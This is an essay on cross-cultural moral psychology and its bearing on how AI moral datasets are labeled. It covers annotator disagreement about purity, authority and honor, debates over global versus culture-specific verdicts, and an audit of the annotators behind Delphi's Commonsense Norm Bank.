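Suppose an item reads "A man put a chemical in the village well, and several people fell ill." One annotator may imagine a poisoner, and another a man who thought he was cleaning the water. If they disagree, the dataset will record a moral disagreement even though they were judging different stories. The item therefore has to state what the man knew and wanted. Its writer should also watch for details that hint at a motive, since mentioning valuables in a bag affected ratings about as much as stating the intent plainly.

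Stating what precautions the man took also helps. Barrett and Saxe suggest that people who depend on scarce water may consider it careless to put anything in a shared well, so they may condemn him for negligence even if they believe he meant no harm. Yasawans also didn't fully accept that the stated accidents were accidental, so the developer should ask annotators whether they think the man acted on purpose. Annotators who answer yes have labeled an intentional act instead of the accident the developer described.

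Communities may need different severity labels even when they agree on the verdict. If the man poisoned the well on purpose, the kinship analysis gives some reason to expect similar severity ratings across societies, so a global label is easier to defend. If he believed the chemical was safe, annotators in country A might call the act slightly bad, while those in country B call it very bad and want him punished. Both groups say he did wrong, so the dataset could store "wrong" as a global label, with a separate severity rating for each culture. A model trained only on the yes-or-no verdict would not learn that the two countries disagree about severity. Where annotators accept the mistake as a full excuse, as people in Los Angeles mostly did, the verdict also differs, so each community needs its own verdict label.

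Severity can also mean several things. According to Kupfer and colleagues, people judge how wrong an act is mainly by intent, but give more weight to the outcome when assigning blame or punishment. Barrett and Saxe cite research in which Americans thought that accident victims should be compensated even if nobody intended the harm. This suggests asking separately how wrong the act was, whether the man deserves punishment and whether he owes the victims anything. Asking both of the first two questions may add little, since ratings of badness and punishment rose and fell together in the 2016 study. Annotators who excuse the man and those who condemn him might well agree about compensation, which that study didn't cover.

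## Where judgments about purity, authority and honor differ

Annotators who disagree about an accident at the village well still agree that poisoning people is a moral matter, but they disagree about whether some other acts are moral matters at all. One annotator might say it is wrong for a man to eat all his meals with his hands because his neighbors use cutlery, but accept it in a country where everyone eats that way. Another might think that nobody anywhere should do it. Psychologists would say that the first annotator sees a convention and the second sees a moral rule. They usually test for this by asking whether the act would be fine as a foreign custom, and whether someone should stop or punish the person. A dataset that records only "wrong" doesn't distinguish the two annotators.

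### Purity and the widow who eats fish

In *Culture and moral development*, Shweder, Mahapatra and Miller (1987) interviewed adults and children in Bhubaneswar, a Hindu temple town in India, and in Hyde Park, a university neighborhood in Chicago. The Indian participants came from Brahmin and "Untouchable" families. The interviews used 39 stories, many of them about food, clothing and the roles of men and women. In one, a widow eats fish. All the Indian groups treated the rules in these stories as universal moral obligations, while the Americans considered some of them conventions. Shweder and his coauthors concluded that people in Bhubaneswar made little or no use of the idea of a convention.

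The developmental psychologist Elliot Turiel, writing with Melanie Killen and Charles Helwig, replied that the two groups were judging different acts. People in Bhubaneswar believed that fish stimulates a woman's sexual appetite, and that a widow who eats it will act on her urges and offend her dead husband's spirit. Unlike the Americans, they therefore thought that her eating fish harmed someone. Americans would presumably also condemn someone who insults a spouse, so both groups may share a morality based on harm and disagree only about what fish does and whether the dead can take offense.

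If Turiel is right, the label "wrong in Bhubaneswar" partly records a factual belief. A developer can't easily remove that belief by rewriting the item. If the developer added that the fish had no effect on the widow's desires, people who expect an effect would find the story odd and might not believe it.

### Harmless but offensive acts in Brazil and the United States

*Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?* (Haidt, Koller and Dias, 1993) tested Turiel's explanation with stories about private acts that offend people but hurt nobody. A family eats its dog after a car kills it. A brother and sister kiss passionately in secret. A man has sex with a dead chicken, then cooks and eats it. In two other stories, which are more about respect than purity, a woman cuts up her old national flag to clean her bathroom, and a son breaks his promise to his dying mother to visit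 her grave every week.

The team interviewed 360 people in Philadelphia and two Brazilian cities, wealthy Porto Alegre and poorer Recife. In each city, they interviewed 30 richer and 30 poorer adults aged 19 to 26, and the same numbers of children aged 10 to 12. The richer adults were university students. The poorer adults included night-school pupils in Recife, maids and gardeners in Porto Alegre, and people who walked past a McDonald's in a poor part of Philadelphia. The table shows the adults' average answers across the five stories.

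| Adults | Called the act at least a little wrong | Condemned it even as a foreign custom | Wanted the person stopped or punished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recife, poorer | 91% | 70% | 63% |
| Recife, students | 63% | 26% | 35% |
| Porto Alegre, poorer | 78% | 64% | 57% |
| Porto Alegre, students | 59% | 29% | 34% |
| Philadelphia, poorer | 85% | 63% | 63% |
| Philadelphia, students | 40% | 14% | 19% |

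The Philadelphia students called 40 percent of the acts wrong but condemned only 14 percent of them as foreign customs, so they often used "wrong" to mean something weaker than a breach of a universal moral rule. The two tests for a moral rule also gave different results in about a quarter of all answers, including the children's. In 14 percent of answers, people condemned the custom everywhere but would have left the person alone, and in 12 percent they wanted the person stopped but accepted the custom abroad. A developer who wants to know whether annotators consider an act a moral matter should ask both whether the person should be stopped and whether the custom would be wrong in another country.

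Adults' judgments differed far more by social class than by country. Averaged over the three cities, poorer adults condemned the foreign custom 43 percentage points more often than students did, while the gap between the Brazilian cities and Philadelphia was 9 points. Haidt has since written that variation by class was much greater than variation between the two countries. This fits the adults better than the children, for whom the gap was 29 points by class and 31 by country.

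A developer who recruited only students in these cities would find much more agreement than one who also asked poorer residents. In Philadelphia, class overlapped with race, since all the poorer participants were Black and all the richer ones were white. But the class gap was also large in Porto Alegre, where everyone in the sample was white.

Part of the class gap may come from students' general reluctance to criticize foreign customs. The interviews also included a story about a girl who pushes a boy off a swing and hurts him. When this was described as a custom in another country, only half the Recife students condemned it, compared with 83 percent of poorer adults there. The class gap among adults shrinks from 43 points to about 15 when people's answers about the harmless acts are compared with their own answers about the push, but it remains statistically significant.

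### How well Turiel's reply holds up

Haidt and his coauthors asked after each story whether anyone was hurt. Adults named some actual or possible harm in 38 percent of cases, usually to the person who did the act, and this share did not differ significantly by city or class. The class gap persisted when the researchers kept only the cases in which a participant saw no harm but would have been bothered to witness the act. In Recife, poorer adults condemned the foreign custom in 76 percent of these cases and students in 33 percent. In Philadelphia, the figures were 60 and 10 percent.

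Beliefs about harm therefore can't explain most of the disagreement about these stories, though they may well explain the disagreement about the widow. People seem to condemn acts as impure even when there is no victim. Similarly, the food-taboo ratings in the ten-society study hardly depended on whether the man knew what he was eating.

An annotator who mentions harm may also have thought of it after reaching a verdict. One child condemned the woman who cut up the flag and then suggested, hesitantly, that the flag might clog the drain. In the groups that mostly condemned the acts, people's answers about whether an act would bother them matched their condemnation of the foreign custom in 70 percent of cases, while their answers about harm matched it in 56 percent. In the mostly permissive groups, answers about harm matched more often, in 66 percent of cases compared with 55 percent for answers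 about being bothered.

The permissive groups were bothered by the acts about as often as the others. Philadelphia students said they would be bothered by 65 percent of the acts, compared with 61 percent for poorer adults in Recife, but the students were less willing to treat being bothered as grounds for condemning someone. A developer can check for this difference by asking annotators whether anyone is hurt and whether the act bothers them. The answers would help the developer tell whether two communities disagree about the facts or about whether an offensive act needs a victim to be wrong.

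### Authority in 19 countries

Authority matters in the case of the son who refuses the wife his father has chosen. Atari and colleagues measured how much people value authority with the revised Moral Foundations Questionnaire. Respondents rate how well each of 36 statements describes them, from 1 ("does not describe me at all") to 5 ("describes me extremely well"). There are six statements for each of the six foundations. One authority statement is that obedience to parents is an important virtue, and others are about strong leaders, traditional values and learning from one's elders. A person's authority score is their average rating of the six authority statements.

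The main cross-national study had 3,902 respondents in 19 countries, about 205 in each. Japan had the lowest average authority score, at 2.67. The other 18 countries were fairly close together, ranging from 3.48 in New Zealand to 4.21 in Nigeria. Individuals within each country varied a lot. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen Nigerian would value authority more than a randomly chosen New Zealander about 75 percent of the time, so a developer who guessed an annotator's view of authority from these two nationalities would often be wrong.

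The samples probably miss some of the variation. PsyPost's *Decoding morality across cultures* (2024) quotes the researchers' caveat that respondents had enough education to complete the survey online. Haidt and his coauthors found their largest differences between university students and less educated adults, so leaving out the least educated people could make countries look more alike than they are.

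A national average can also hide disputes about authority. In *Moral Development in Culture*, Wainryb (2005) criticizes psychologists who treat a culture as having one outlook. She argues that people with little power often see a practice differently from those with more, and that children challenge their parents' control over personal matters from an early age. In the marriage case, sons in country B may be much less convinced of a father's authority than fathers are.

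### How the foundations fit together

Atari and colleagues also looked at which foundations tend to go together. For each country, they estimated how strongly each pair of scores was related after accounting for the other four, then used an algorithm to sort the foundations into clusters. In Ireland and New Zealand, care and equality formed one cluster and the other four foundations formed another. A sample from the United States showed the same division. In Peru, equality and purity formed a cluster of their own. In the other 16 countries, all six foundations belonged to a single cluster.

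American research often separates people who care about individuals from people who care about the group. These results suggest that the distinction applies less well in other countries. In 14 of the 19 countries studied, authority had the strongest total links to the other moral foundations. In most of the countries, someone who values a father's authority is also likely to say that they care about people who suffer, so a developer shouldn't assume that such an annotator is indifferent to the son.

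Even the two kinds of fairness, equality and proportionality, correlated differently across countries, at 0.47 in the United Arab Emirates and −0.04 in Belgium. Some of these differences between countries are probably noise, because each sample had only about 205 people.

### When equal scores mean different things

Comparing two countries' scores makes sense only if the questions work the same way in both. Researchers call this measurement invariance. It means that two people with the same level of concern give the same answer on average, wherever they live. For a single statement, a simple model is

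answer = *a* + *b* × concern + random error.

Here *a* is the starting level of the answer and *b* is how much the answer rises as concern rises. Suppose the translation used in country B replaces "obedience" with a word closer to "politeness". People in B agree with the statement more readily, so *a* is half a point higher there. If both countries care equally about obedience, B will still score half a point higher, and the researchers will report a difference that doesn't exist. If people in B care less about obedience, just enough to lower their answers by half a point, the two countries' scores will be equal despite the real difference.

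Atari and colleagues estimated how many of these values of *a* and *b* differed from country to country, and treated up to 25 percent as acceptable. Almost all the differences were in *a*. For authority, 16.7 percent of the values of *a* differed. Loyalty was just under the limit, at 24.6 percent, and purity exceeded it, at 39.5 percent. The least comparable purity statement was that people should treat the human body like a temple. The researchers therefore advise caution in comparing national averages for purity, which also have the widest range among the 18 countries other than Japan, from 2.51 in Ireland to 4.19 in Egypt.

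*The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable across WEIRD and non-WEIRD cultures* (Doğruyol and colleagues, 2019) tested a short form of the older questionnaire in 30 societies. The same five types of concern appeared, but how individual statements related to those concerns differed between Western and other societies.

### Habits of answering

A response style is a habit of answering in a certain way, largely regardless of the question. Some people agree with most statements, some choose the ends of the scale, and others stay in the middle, as the Yasawans may have done when they judged stories about intent. On the revised questionnaire, agreeing always raises the score, so someone who tends to agree will appear to care more about everything it measures.

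Egypt had the highest national average on five of the six foundations, and Japan had the lowest on five. Egyptians may have stronger moral concerns of almost every kind, or they may be more willing to say that a statement describes them extremely well.

A rough check is to subtract a country's average across all six foundations from its score on each one. The result shows how much people value authority or purity compared with their other concerns.

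| Country | Average of all six | Authority | Authority minus average | Purity | Purity minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 4.18 | 4.18 | 0.00 | 4.19 | +0.01 |
| Nigeria | 3.91 | 4.21 | +0.30 | 3.80 | −0.11 |
| Peru | 3.42 | 3.81 | +0.39 | 3.00 | −0.42 |
| Ireland | 3.33 | 3.49 | +0.16 | 2.51 | −0.82 |
| New Zealand | 3.22 | 3.48 | +0.26 | 2.58 | −0.64 |
| Japan | 2.73 | 2.67 | −0.06 | 2.63 | −0.10 |

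The national differences in authority scores almost disappear. The gap between Egypt and Japan falls from 1.51 points to 0.06, the gap between Nigeria and New Zealand falls from 0.73 to 0.04, and Peru now ranks above Egypt. The purity gap between Egypt and Ireland shrinks from 1.68 to 0.83 but remains substantial. This calculation can overcorrect, because it also removes any real tendency to care more about all six concerns. Still, it shows that the evidence for large national differences in authority depends heavily on how people use the scale.

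Tests of invariance don't solve this problem, because if everyone in a country adds half a point to every answer, the data look exactly as they would if people there cared more. A habit of agreeing could also help explain the single cluster in most countries, since it makes all six scores rise and fall together.

Response styles can also hide differences. If people in B strongly favor obedience but avoid the ends of the scale, they may answer 4, the same as people in A who mildly favor it. Both habits would affect the answers less if the question made annotators choose between the father and the son.

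### Honor and the answer to an insult

In research on morality, honor usually means a reputation that people must defend and can lose if they let an insult pass. The best-known experiments are in *Insult, Aggression, and the Southern Culture of Honor* (1996), for which Dov Cohen, Richard Nisbett and colleagues studied white male students at the University of Michigan who had grown up in the northern or southern United States. An accomplice bumped into some of the students in a corridor and called them a rude name. The stress hormone cortisol rose by 79 percent in insulted southerners and 42 percent in southerners who weren't insulted. Among northerners, it rose by 33 percent in those who were insulted and 39 percent in those who weren't. Insulted southerners also behaved more aggressively in later tests.

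These experiments measured how men react to an insult, not what they consider right. Nisbett and Cohen's surveys, which are closer to moral labels, found that white southern men were more likely than northerners to approve of violence in self-defense or in reply to an insult, but not of violence in general. An item that reads only "A man hits another man" could therefore miss the difference, while one in which the second man has insulted the first man's mother might show it.

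Research in Turkey suggests that the kind of insult matters too. In *Confrontation Versus Withdrawal* (2013), Susan Cross, Ayse Uskul and colleagues asked people in Turkey and the northern United States to judge someone who confronted an offender or walked away. Turkish participants viewed a person who walked away from a rude remark more favorably than Americans did, but they also viewed a person who confronted a false accusation more favorably. A developer who assumed that people in an "honor culture" approve of answering every insult would mislabel the case of the rude remark.

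The revised Moral Foundations Questionnaire has no honor scale. Atari and colleagues list honor as a possible further foundation but note that no measure of it is valid across cultures. This limits datasets whose annotators took the questionnaire, such as D3CODE, a collection of ratings of offensive language. Two annotators may have the same six scores and still disagree about whether a man should fight someone who calls him a thief. A developer could not use the dataset to trace their disagreement to honor, and might dismiss it as an individual quirk. The loyalty and authority scores may partly reflect concern for a family's reputation, but they are no substitute for a measure of honor. A developer who expects items about insults, revenge or family shame could ask annotators a few separate questions about honor, though comparing the answers across countries would raise the same problems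 of translation and response style.

### What varies in each domain

| Domain | What varies | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Purity | The verdict, and whether the act is a moral matter at all | Fairly strong for private offensive acts, especially between social classes. National questionnaire averages are hard to compare. |
| Authority | How much weight people say they give it, which could change the verdict when it conflicts with another concern | Weak for large national differences, since response style could account for much of the gap. The questionnaire doesn't collect verdicts on cases. |
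| Honor | The verdict on confronting or attacking someone after an insult or accusation | Moderate for the American South and for the comparison with Turkey. Wider comparisons lack a measure that is valid across cultures. |

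## Arguments for one global set of verdicts and for several

People in Bhubaneswar condemned a widow for eating fish, while Americans in Hyde Park saw no harm in it. A developer still has to decide which verdict a model should learn. That is a moral and political question, and researchers who accept the same survey data give opposite answers to it.

### Why one verdict for everyone

The main argument for global labels is that the majority in a community can wrong some of its members. Suppose 70 percent of annotators in one country approve of a husband who hits his wife for disobeying him. A culture-conditioned dataset would record the act as acceptable there. If the wife asks a chatbot trained on this dataset whether he wronged her, it would give her the majority's opinion, which may be part of what she needs protection from.

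Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, argue that such cases are too common to treat as exceptions. They cite UNICEF estimates that about 80 percent of children aged 2 to 14 experience violent discipline in a given month, and that about 30 percent of adults think physical punishment is necessary to raise a child properly. They also count well over two billion adults in countries where most people reject homosexuality. That figure seems to include every adult in those countries, but a majority of them would still be more than a billion people. They say that a model trained to reproduce each group's usual views on women or outsiders would only offer "a menu" of biases.

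Asking the victims doesn't always help. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, the philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020) cites the economist Amartya Sen's observation that people who have had few opportunities may come to expect little. The wife might say her husband did nothing wrong because she has never seen a marriage without violence. Gabriel also warns against automatically counting people's preferences about how others should live. A vote on the son who refuses his father's choice of wife counts those preferences and gives each neighbor as much say over the marriage as the son has.

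Human rights offer a basis for moral labels that doesn't depend on a majority vote, because a person has a right whether or not the neighbors approve. If rights depended on local approval, they would protect only people whom the majority already wanted to protect. Under Article 16 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, a marriage requires the free and full consent of both spouses. The son in country B has that right even though four of the five annotators there think he did wrong.

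Advocates of global labels also appeal to equal treatment. They argue that two women with the same injury who ask the same question shouldn't get different help because of their nationality. Gabriel adds that governing a territory doesn't give anyone the right to decide how AI is used there, and that AI, like the internet, may be hard to divide into national versions.

Someone still has to choose the global verdicts. Kazeev and Phan propose a "floor" of competence, factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness that no culture's values may override. They choose these because researchers can check them against something other than opinion, such as whether a forecast came true. But this floor permits much of what they want to rule out. No test of accuracy shows that hitting a wife is wrong, and they concede that values such as gender roles have no external benchmark. By lawfulness they mean predictable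 and uniform rules, so a country that uniformly punished gay couples would apparently meet the standard. Ruling out such practices requires a moral premise, such as a human right, that people who favor several verdicts may not share.

### Why several verdicts

In practice, global labels have often come from one country. Delphi, a model released in 2021, gave a moral verdict on any situation a user described. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Word on Machine Ethics* that the annotators of its source datasets, where described, were overwhelmingly white and in the United States. A user in B who asked Delphi about the son would probably have received an American answer with no sign that it was American. *Culture in the Code* (2026) argues more broadly that aligning AI with "human" values often means aligning it with Western ones. *Fluent but Foreign* (2025) argues that even regionally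 developed models fail to match local values.

A single verdict also leaves out what other people think. If the dataset records only that the son's refusal is acceptable, the model learns nothing about how B will react. Its reply to him might be that his father will soon get over it, when his family is more likely to cut him off. Even Kazeev and Phan accept this point, calling career advice that assumes individualist goals in a collectivist user "incompetent, not principled".

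The third argument concerns legitimacy. The political philosopher John Rawls held that reasonable people will always disagree about how to live. Gabriel infers that even a developer who had discovered the true morality probably couldn't persuade everyone else of it. Building that morality into a powerful technology would therefore impose it on people who disagree, which could become a form of domination. Merging everyone's opinions doesn't solve this. Talat and colleagues call that approach "populism without democracy", because it appeals to majorities but gives nobody a chance to argue back.

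Culture-conditioned labels have a legitimacy problem too. The people of B did not choose the five paid annotators to speak for their country, and the annotators may not see themselves as doing so. In *Label from Somewhere* (2026), annotators explained their labels with phrases such as "as a non-binary person" and "women in my family". *'Too much alignment; not enough culture'* (2025) objects that sorting people by nationality or survey values reduces cultures to static stereotypes. In *Rethinking AI Cultural Alignment*, Bravansky, Trhlik and Barez (2025) propose asking which values matter for a particular system and letting users shape it as they interact with it, instead of building in survey averages. This would let the son speak for himself, but it would also let his father do so if the father is the one using the chatbot.

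### From disagreement to relativism

Some people defend several verdicts on the more radical ground that moral truth itself differs between societies, a view known as moral relativism. In 1947, while the United Nations was debating universal human rights, the American Anthropological Association declared that moral values are relative to cultures and that nobody can show one culture's values to be better than another's. Philosophers who defend forms of relativism today include Jesse Prinz, David Velleman and David Wong. Applied to moral labels, the argument runs as follows:

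1. Societies disagree deeply about right and wrong.
2. Evidence and reasoning cannot settle many of these disagreements.
3. Therefore, a moral verdict is true only relative to a society's standards.
4. Therefore, no society should impose its verdicts on another.
5. Therefore, a model should give each community its own verdict.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004), philosophers generally agree that disagreement alone doesn't establish relativism, and most also deny that tolerance follows from relativism.

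Societies may disagree less deeply than their verdicts suggest, since some disputes, like the one over the widow's fish, may be about facts. Cultures also have dissenters, so "B's standards" may just be the views of whoever holds power there. Still, some disagreements don't seem to come from different beliefs about the facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) describes an argument by John Doris, Alexandra Plakias and Stephen Stich that one example is the American South's acceptance of violent responses to insults. They make this argument tentatively, because Southerners and Northerners might agree if they reflected more.

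Moral disagreements that remain unsettled may still be resolvable. Self-interest and prejudice can keep a dispute going, and the philosopher Derek Parfit pointed out that people have pursued secular moral reasoning for only a short time. Scientists also disagree, but that doesn't make the age of the Earth depend on one's society. Even J. L. Mackie, who believed that there are no moral facts, granted that disagreement doesn't prove this view. He argued that people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, rather than the reverse. That may well be how they form the opinion, but they could acquire a true belief this way as easily as a false one.

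Even a permanent disagreement wouldn't show that relativism is true. There could be a moral truth that nobody can establish, or no moral truth of any kind. In the second case, "wrong relative to B's standards" would be no more a moral truth than "wrong everywhere".

Tolerance doesn't logically follow from relativism, because "No society should impose its verdicts on another" is itself a moral verdict. If moral verdicts are true only relative to a society's standards, this one is true only for societies that value tolerance, and a society that believes in spreading its morality does nothing wrong by its own standards. Relativism may still make people more tolerant in practice. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* mentions the argument that relativism encourages people to understand other cultures on their own terms, and psychologists have found some correlation between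 relativism and tolerance.

Relativism also doesn't determine whose standards a model should use, so it doesn't establish the case for several verdicts. In its more common version, people judge everyone by their own standards. A relativist developer in country A could therefore label the son's refusal "acceptable", mean "acceptable by A's standards", and ship that label worldwide without contradiction. The case for several verdicts doesn't need relativism either, because a developer who thinks moral truth is the same everywhere can still store culture-conditioned labels, which only record what people in each community think.

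### From agreement to validity

It would be convenient for advocates of global labels if universal agreement showed that a verdict was right. Averaging opinions does work for some questions. In 1907, the statistician Francis Galton reported on a contest to guess the weight of an ox, in which the average guess came very close to the true weight. A simple model shows why:

guess = true weight + shared error + individual error.

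If individual errors are independent and typically about 50 kilograms, they will typically shift the average of 100 guesses by only about 5 kilograms (50/√100). But if a thick coat makes the ox look 30 kilograms heavier to everyone, the average stays 30 kilograms too high however many people guess. Weighing the ox would reveal that error, but there is no comparable way to check moral judgments. Talat and colleagues go further and call it a category error to treat morality like the weight of an ox. But even if there are moral facts, polling more people doesn't remove a mistake they all share.

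Shared moral mistakes seem to have been common. Talat and colleagues quote John Stuart Mill's remark that a belief everyone holds in one age can seem absurd in a later one, and they give the justification of slavery in the United States as an example of a once widely accepted view.

Some philosophers argue that growing agreement, for example about slavery, is evidence of moral truth. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this argument fails if people's ways of life explain their agreement as well as their disagreement. For instance, every society has to raise children, so people would probably approve of parents who look after their children whether or not there is a moral fact to discover.

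When people across cultures widely agree on a moral verdict, a developer has two reasons to use a global label, though neither shows that the verdict is correct. First, some philosophers hold that people should be less confident in a belief when equally capable thinkers reject it, and wide agreement removes that reason for doubt. Second, the developer is less open to the charge of imposing values on others, because people who already condemn a man for stealing his neighbor's boat lose little when a model is trained to condemn him too.

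### Positions in between

Rawls thought that people with different moral outlooks could agree on principles for a particular purpose, each for their own reasons, which he called an overlapping consensus. Gabriel sees human rights as a possible example. Some people support them because they think human life is sacred, others because they see a contract between citizen and state, and others because rights have a record of preventing harm. In the case of the father who locks up his son, two annotators might both object, one because the son has a right to his freedom and the other because a good father would persuade his son instead.

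However, annotators can agree on a label without having reached an overlapping consensus about AI. An annotator in B may condemn the father and still think that a foreign company's chatbot should not judge him. To learn whether annotators think a model should apply their verdict to everyone, a developer would have to ask them. Gabriel himself thinks it may be premature to talk of a consensus on AI. A review of 84 sets of AI principles found convergence on five principles, including justice and privacy, but these meant different things in different sets, and regions such as Africa and Central Asia were underrepresented.

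In *Thick and Thin* (1994), the political theorist Michael Walzer distinguished thin morality, the small part that people recognize across cultures, from thick morality, the detailed code of one community. He recalled television pictures of people marching in Prague in 1989 with signs that read "Truth" and "Justice". Viewers abroad understood and supported the marchers, although they might have disagreed with them about matters such as how to distribute health care. The judgment that a father shouldn't imprison his son plausibly belongs to the thin part, while how much a son owes his father belongs to the thick part. *Positive Alignment* (2026) makes a similar suggestion for AI, that organizations can build on values that recur across cultures, such as bodily and psychological safety, without assuming agreement about everything else. A value such as safety is still too abstract to determine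 the labels of most items, as the disputes over revenge and punishment show.

A human-rights floor is firmer because it doesn't depend on how annotators vote. It also gives the mixed scheme the rule it needs for its shared core, which is that an item gets a global label if the act violates a right. Culture-conditioned labels can cover the rest. But the developer has to decide which rights to include. Gabriel notes that rights against being harmed have wide support but settle only some cases, while rights to goods and services offer more guidance but have less support. Human rights also mainly govern how states treat individuals, so it's unclear what they require of a chatbot.

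The floor also settles only part of the son's case. His right to refuse means that nobody may force him to marry, but he could still have done something wrong, since people can have a right to do things that others may reasonably criticize, such as ignoring a lonely parent. The dataset could therefore store "the father may not force him" as a global label and keep separate answers from A and B on whether the son treated his father badly.

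The two sides partly agree. Kazeev and Phan want models to adapt to local manners and to tradeoffs such as individualism against collectivism, as long as the models still meet a universal minimum. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position: A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, allow developers to exclude some answers for reasons such as safety. The two sides mainly disagree about how much the universal minimum should include and whether it or local variation should come first when developers design a model.

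### Three ways for a model to be pluralistic

Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three ways a model can reflect more than one view. An Overton-pluralistic model presents every reasonable answer to a question. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of ideas the public considers acceptable at a given time. A steerably pluralistic model adopts a perspective when a user or developer specifies it. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. The table applies these definitions to the question "Did the son do wrong?", using the annotators' votes in B.

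| Form of pluralism | What the model does | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | Presents the case for the son and the case for the father | False balance between a strong view and a weak one |
| Steerable | Answers "yes" when asked for B's perspective | Stereotyping people in B |
| Distributional | Answers "yes" 80 percent of the time and "no" 20 percent | Repeating harmful opinions as often as people hold them |

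All three forms need more information than a pooled majority label contains. Even under Overton pluralism, the choice of annotators affects which communities' views are included. Suppose a developer counts an answer as reasonable if at least 20 percent of annotators give it. If a share *s* of the pool comes from A, where nobody condemns the son, the expected share who call him wrong is 0.8(1 − *s*). This falls below 20 percent when *s* is above 0.75. A developer who recruits 80 percent of annotators from A should therefore expect to leave out the majority view in B.

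### Reporting, advising and refusing

The case for culture-conditioned labels is strongest when a model reports what a community thinks. If a user asks how most people in B would judge the son, a survey can check the answer, and a global label of "acceptable" would produce a false one. Someone who believes the son did nothing wrong can still want the model to report B's opinion accurately.

The model's wording has to make clear that it is reporting a community's view. Delphi's developers described it as a model of descriptive ethics, meaning that it captured what people think. But when they entered "Drinking coffee if you're Mormon", it answered "you shouldn't". Talat and colleagues argue that such verdicts are prescriptions, whatever the developers intended. Delphi could have reported instead that "the Mormon church has traditionally discouraged coffee". An answer such as "most people we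 asked in B think he did wrong, but one in five disagreed" also gives the user the community's view without endorsing it or hiding the dissenters.

Advice is different because the user wants to know what to do. If the son asks whether he should refuse, B's opinion helps him predict the consequences of refusing, but it doesn't settle what he should do. People who ask how to resist a custom are also probably more likely than their neighbors to disagree with it, so the majority's verdict may suit them especially badly. Sorensen and colleagues suggest Overton pluralism for advice, partly because models often give confident but inconsistent advice that influences users' judgment. The model would then give the son the reasons on both sides, and a human-rights floor would stop it from telling him that he has to obey.

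The argument for conditioning is weakest when a model decides whether to refuse a request that could hurt someone else. Suppose the father asks how to lock his son's door from the outside. Even if everyone else in B approved, the son would not have consented. If the model helps fathers in B but not in A, it gives sons in B less protection because of where they live. Local knowledge can still help a model apply a global rule. A rule against insulting people, for example, requires knowing which words are insults in B. Conditioning is easier to defend for requests that offend people but hurt nobody, such as a request for a dog meat recipe, although a strict local rule would bind residents who don't share the taboo.

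*D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) found substantial differences between regions in offensiveness ratings, but cautions that a group's greater tendency to find content offensive doesn't necessarily mean that moderation policies should differ for that group. It also doesn't treat any group's labels as more correct than another's. One comment in its dataset complained about transgender athletes and students. The combined ratings for North America and for the Arab countries marked it as offensive, while those for Western Europe and sub-Saharan Africa did not. Some annotators may have objected to the comment's hostility and others to any mention of the topic, and these objections would support different policies. To justify a policy, the developer also needs to know whom the content could harm and what the policy is meant to achieve.

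A dataset can keep these purposes apart by storing opinions separately from instructions about what a model should do. For the husband who hits his wife, it could record that 70 percent of annotators in his country approve, so that a model can report this accurately. It could also include a global label that trains the model not to help him.

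## Who has labeled moral and safety datasets so far

A dataset can show that 70 percent of a country's annotators approve of an act only if it includes where each annotator came from. Saakyan and colleagues found that most safety datasets lack this information. The collection used to train Delphi is a good place to start an audit because it is large and critics have closely examined the people who produced it.

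### The Norm Bank behind Delphi

Delphi learned its verdicts from the Commonsense Norm Bank, a set of about 1.7 million moral judgments that Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) describe in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* The team compiled it from five existing datasets. The largest is Social Chemistry, whose annotators read about everyday situations, many from Reddit forums and the advice column Dear Abby, and wrote rules of thumb such as "it's rude to run the blender at 5am". Moral Stories has short narratives in which a character follows or breaks a rule. ETHICS has brief scenarios that its makers chose to be uncontroversial, and the Social Bias Inference Corpus has social media posts that annotators checked for offensive content. Scruples adds a small number of comparisons between two acts.

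| Source | Share of the Norm Bank | What the Delphi team reports about the annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry | 86.7% | 137 people; 89% white; 94% had spent ten or more years in the US |
| Moral Stories | 8.6% | 77% white; 98.5% located in the US |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | 1.7% | 82% white; no country given |
| Scruples | 1.7% | Nothing |
| ETHICS | 1.3% | Nothing |

The 1.7 million figure greatly overstates how many judgments people made. Social Chemistry contains 292,000 rules of thumb. The Delphi team turned them into about 1.45 million examples, roughly five per rule, by rephrasing them as questions, adding the original situation or reversing the verdict. For instance, the team reversed the rule that it is kind to protect the feelings of others into the statement that it is rude to do so, and trained Delphi to reject that statement.

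About 87 percent of the Norm Bank comes from a project with 137 annotators, an average of about 10,600 examples per person. Adding more rephrasings would make the dataset bigger without adding anyone's opinion, so an auditor should check the number of annotators before the number of examples.

### How well the team documented its annotators

Talat and colleagues complained that the first version of the Delphi paper used the word "diverse" 16 times without showing that the annotators differed in age, gender or background. Their peer-reviewed paper, *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2022), adds that a model trained on annotators' judgments can at best mimic the specific population that supplied its data, as it was at that time.

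They also objected that the Delphi team hadn't described its own crowdworkers. The complaint is fair, but the missing information affects Delphi's test scores more than its training labels. According to Jiang and colleagues, the Norm Bank kept its sources' labels unchanged, and the team's workers judged whether Delphi's answers were plausible, with three workers per answer and a majority vote. The workers' backgrounds still matter, because graders who share the annotators' background will probably accept answers that people elsewhere would reject.

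The revised Delphi paper includes a table of annotator demographics for three of its five sources, and those three supplied about 97 percent of the examples. The table still leaves out country of birth, religion and politics, but the stronger criticism of the training labels is now that the annotator pool was narrow, rather than that its demographics were unreported.

### Whose morality Delphi's answers resemble

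Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022) tested Delphi directly in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, since a skewed pool doesn't prove that a model's answers are skewed. They adapted three questionnaires that psychologists use to study people's morality. Delphi classifies statements as good, bad or neutral and can't answer on a seven-point scale, so they wrote several versions of most statements and averaged the results.

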